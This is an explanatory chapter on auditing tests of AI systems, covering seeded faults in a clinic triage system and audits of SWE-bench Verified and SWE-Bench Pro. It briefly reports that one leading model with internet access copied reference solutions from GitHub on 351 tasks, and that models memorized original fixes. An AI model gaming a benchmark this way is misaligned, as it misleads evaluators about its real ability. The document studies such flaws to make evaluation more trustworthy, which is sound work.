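If the tester has no faulty systems, she can make some. A *seeded fault* is one put into a system on purpose to see whether the tests catch it. In the filter and the queue software, an engineer can change a line of code. The engineer can't write a wrong rule directly into the model's weights, but can train a copy on messages with some marks reversed, or add code that changes the answer to "routine" for certain messages.

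Suppose she makes 20 faulty versions of the clinic's system, each with one fault, and the tests catch 14. The six misses have different causes:

| Faulty version | Why the tests missed it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The filter deletes messages that contain a web link | No test message has a link | Add one |
| The queue software loses messages sent at exactly midnight | No test message has that time | Add one |
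| The filter cuts messages after 1,900 characters instead of 2,000 | The symptom in the long test message ends at character 1,500 | Move the symptom closer to the limit |
| The model marks swelling after a new medicine routine | The expected mark came from an old version with the same fault | Have a nurse mark the message afresh |
| The software changes "urgent" to "routine" in one run out of ten | The tests ran each message once, and the fault happened not to appear | Run the important messages more often |
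| A setting that nothing uses has the wrong value | The fault has no effect on any output | Leave it out of the count |

The tests caught 14 of the 20 faults (70%), or 14 of 19 (74%) without the harmless one. This rate applies only to the faults the engineer thought of, and real faults may be harder to catch. The reasons for the misses are more useful than the rate, because only two of the six misses call for a new kind of message. After she improves the tests, she should make a new set of faults, since the improved tests were written to catch the old ones.

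### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Two audits OpenAI published in 2026 show how flawed a widely used test set can be. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the project's code and must write a *patch*, a code change that solves the problem. Hidden tests then grade the patch. Programmers wrote these tests as part of the original fix, to check that particular solution.

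OpenAI knew that some of the tests in SWE-bench were unfair, so it had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable subset. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) covers the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

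| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests tied to one implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

One of the 49 involves pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to add type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value to expect, to the diagrams pylint draws. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but the task description never mentions that name. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but uses a different function name fails before the tests check any diagrams. Running the tests on two or three other correct patches would have exposed this.

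The 26 tasks with unmentioned features include one from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three problems in one function, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fixed that problem and failed on the other two.

The first reviewers missed these flaws partly because they had less to compare against. Olivia Watkins, an OpenAI researcher, said in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that a flaw is much easier to find when looking at a strong model's best attempt than in the abstract.

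### Why 59% of the sample is not 59% of the benchmark

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model often failed them, and unfair tests cause failures. The 59.4% therefore can't be applied to all 500 tasks:

```
share of the audited tasks:  82 / 138 = 59.4%
share of the benchmark:      82 / 500 = 16.4%
```

If the reviewers were right about the 82 tasks, 16.4% is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can be passed, but some may require an unstated detail that o3 happened to supply, and others may accept wrong patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise points out that a sample chosen for failures can show what goes wrong, but that estimating how often requires a representative sample. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10%, which now looks too low.

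*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 tasks by asking two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable correct patch would pass each task's tests. It flagged a task only if both answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%.

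To check the flags, the researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and reran the patches that had failed only those tests. Of these 2,186 patches, 61% now passed. Some may still be wrong, because loosening even a fair test lets more patches pass. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they read had missed a case closely related to the reported one. Still, the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests reject correct patches.

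### When a model remembers what the task leaves out

Some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had put in this category. One of them came from Django, a popular tool for building websites. Its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The model used its memory of the project's later history to fill in a requirement missing from the description.

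Contamination and unfair tests together can distort a comparison more than either would alone. Suppose two models each solve 376 of the 418 tasks outside OpenAI's list of 82. One wasn't trained on the original fixes and passes none of the 82, so it scores 75.2%. The other is no better at programming but has memorized enough of the fixes to pass 31 of the 82, so it scores 81.4%.

OpenAI then tested how widespread such memorization was. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to question another model about what it had memorized, adapting its approach along the way. A judge model rated how much specific information the questioned model revealed. Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer in the strongest cases, and people read the published examples. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce original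 fixes or details of the descriptions for some tasks. Rewording the tasks would not necessarily remove this advantage, since a model can also learn from semantic duplicates.

The probe shows that these models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not report for how many tasks, or how often remembering it helped. Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that public data doesn't make such benchmarks invalid, pointing out that models scored about 0% at first. The fixes were already public then, so exposure alone was not enough to solve the tasks. But later models may remember more, so those early scores are weak evidence about them.

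Passing an unfair test also doesn't prove that a model remembered the answer. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on that model, the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It must therefore have passed at least about 51 of the 82 flawed tasks, even if it solved all 418 others. The summary also reports that the model's gains remained after strict filtering for contamination. Aggarwal and Hu list three ways to meet an unstated requirement: recalling it, guessing it, or inferring it from the surrounding code. For example, a strong programmer can sometimes infer a function's name from how the project names its other functions. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the missing details with and without the project's code, which would help separate inference from memory.

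### Tests that accept wrong patches

OpenAI's February audit started from failures, so it was poorly suited to finding wrong patches that had passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for these in SWE-bench Verified. Its researchers generated plausible but wrong patches, similar to seeded faults, and added tests that reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which only 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, so the rate depends heavily on which systems and tests researchers use.

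Tests added to catch more faults can also unfairly reject correct solutions. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS inspected its additions, found new tests tied to the reference solution's behavior in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them. Anyone who adds tests should therefore check again that correct solutions pass.

Human reviewers need checking as well. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers decided whether they would accept patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. They would have accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR compared the models' patches with that rate rather than with 100%. The clinic could set a similar baseline by mixing replies from experienced nurses into the drafts it asks reviewers to read.

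### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter first read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents that could read the project's code and run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all tasks). Separately, five engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1%). Their views on the kind of flaw overlapped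 with the agents' in 74% of cases.

OpenAI again found overly strict tests and missing requirements, as well as misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one case in which the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test expected two.

It also found tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). Strict tests lower a model's score and weak tests raise it, so if a benchmark has both, the total may look reasonable even though many individual results are wrong.

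The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how many of the other 445 are broken, or how often the engineers would have called a sound task broken. Even so, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a replacement.

Others had warned about the benchmark earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks in which weak tests were the most common problem. One task is to add a way to register on a website without an email address, but every test still supplies one. Another has fault-enforcing tests, which only a wrong program can pass. They require the program to answer "false" when it checks whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain 3.

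In May, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random and used a model to judge the patches AI agents wrote for them. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve is not a neutral party, since it makes a competing benchmark, for which it reported far lower error rates.

### A developer auditing tests that its own models fail

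OpenAI has an interest in these results too. Its models lose points on unfair tests, and an audit that starts from failures mostly finds errors that lowered scores. The timing in July also drew criticism. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI published the audit in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) relayed complaints of a double standard, because its competitor Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro.

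Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's motive was not purely selfish. Latent Space pointed out that OpenAI's models were not leading on SWE-Bench Pro when the company recommended it in February. In June, before OpenAI's audit, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The best evidence comes from people who don't work for OpenAI. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 258 of the 731 tasks (35%) as too strict, though they had no set of sound tasks from this benchmark on which to measure false alarms. The makers of SWE-Bench Pro, who had every reason to defend it, replied in October with the revised version by Dan and colleagues. They spent 404 hours of engineers' time on the audits' warnings and repaired or removed 480 tasks in all:

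| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The first three rows total 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agents. The categories don't match exactly, but a developer and a benchmark maker with opposite interests arrived at similar figures.

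On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5, solves 99.4%, so faults in the tasks probably caused many earlier failures. The researchers compared results on 27 tasks before and after their instructions were repaired. On 18 of them, every system had failed before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. However, the models may have memorized the fixes, which were public before the models were trained. Some of the old scores were also too high. One leading model with internet access had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

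### Repairing a test without favouring anyone

A tester can repair the pylint task by rewriting the test to check the diagram instead of the function's name, or by adding the name to the instructions. Aggarwal and Hu loosened tests, which risks letting wrong patches through. Dan and colleagues changed instructions and kept the expected behaviour the same, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Changing instructions can give away part of the solution, so they removed tasks whose tests depended on how the original programmer had written the code. For the clinic, changing the test is usually better, since patients won't add details to their messages to suit a test.

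Whoever makes the repairs should publish them task by task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its findings but not its labels for individual tasks, which made its audit less useful to others. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed broken tasks from SWE-Bench Pro only where someone had released evidence about the specific task. It removed 112 based on another public audit and just one based on OpenAI's. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the audit's results, the hidden requirements, the checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark.

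A second score can change a decision. Suppose two suppliers' systems take the clinic's 1,000 tests, and an audit finds that 40 of the tests are unfair:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, all 1,000 tests | 900 (90.0%) | 910 (91.0%) |
| Passed, the 40 unfair tests | 10 | 30 |
| Passed, the other 960 tests | 890 (92.7%) | 880 (91.7%) |

Removing the 40 tests puts supplier A ahead, so supplier B will want to know who chose them and why. The clinic can justify the choice only if the auditors decided which tests to remove without seeing which supplier would gain, and recorded a reason for each one.
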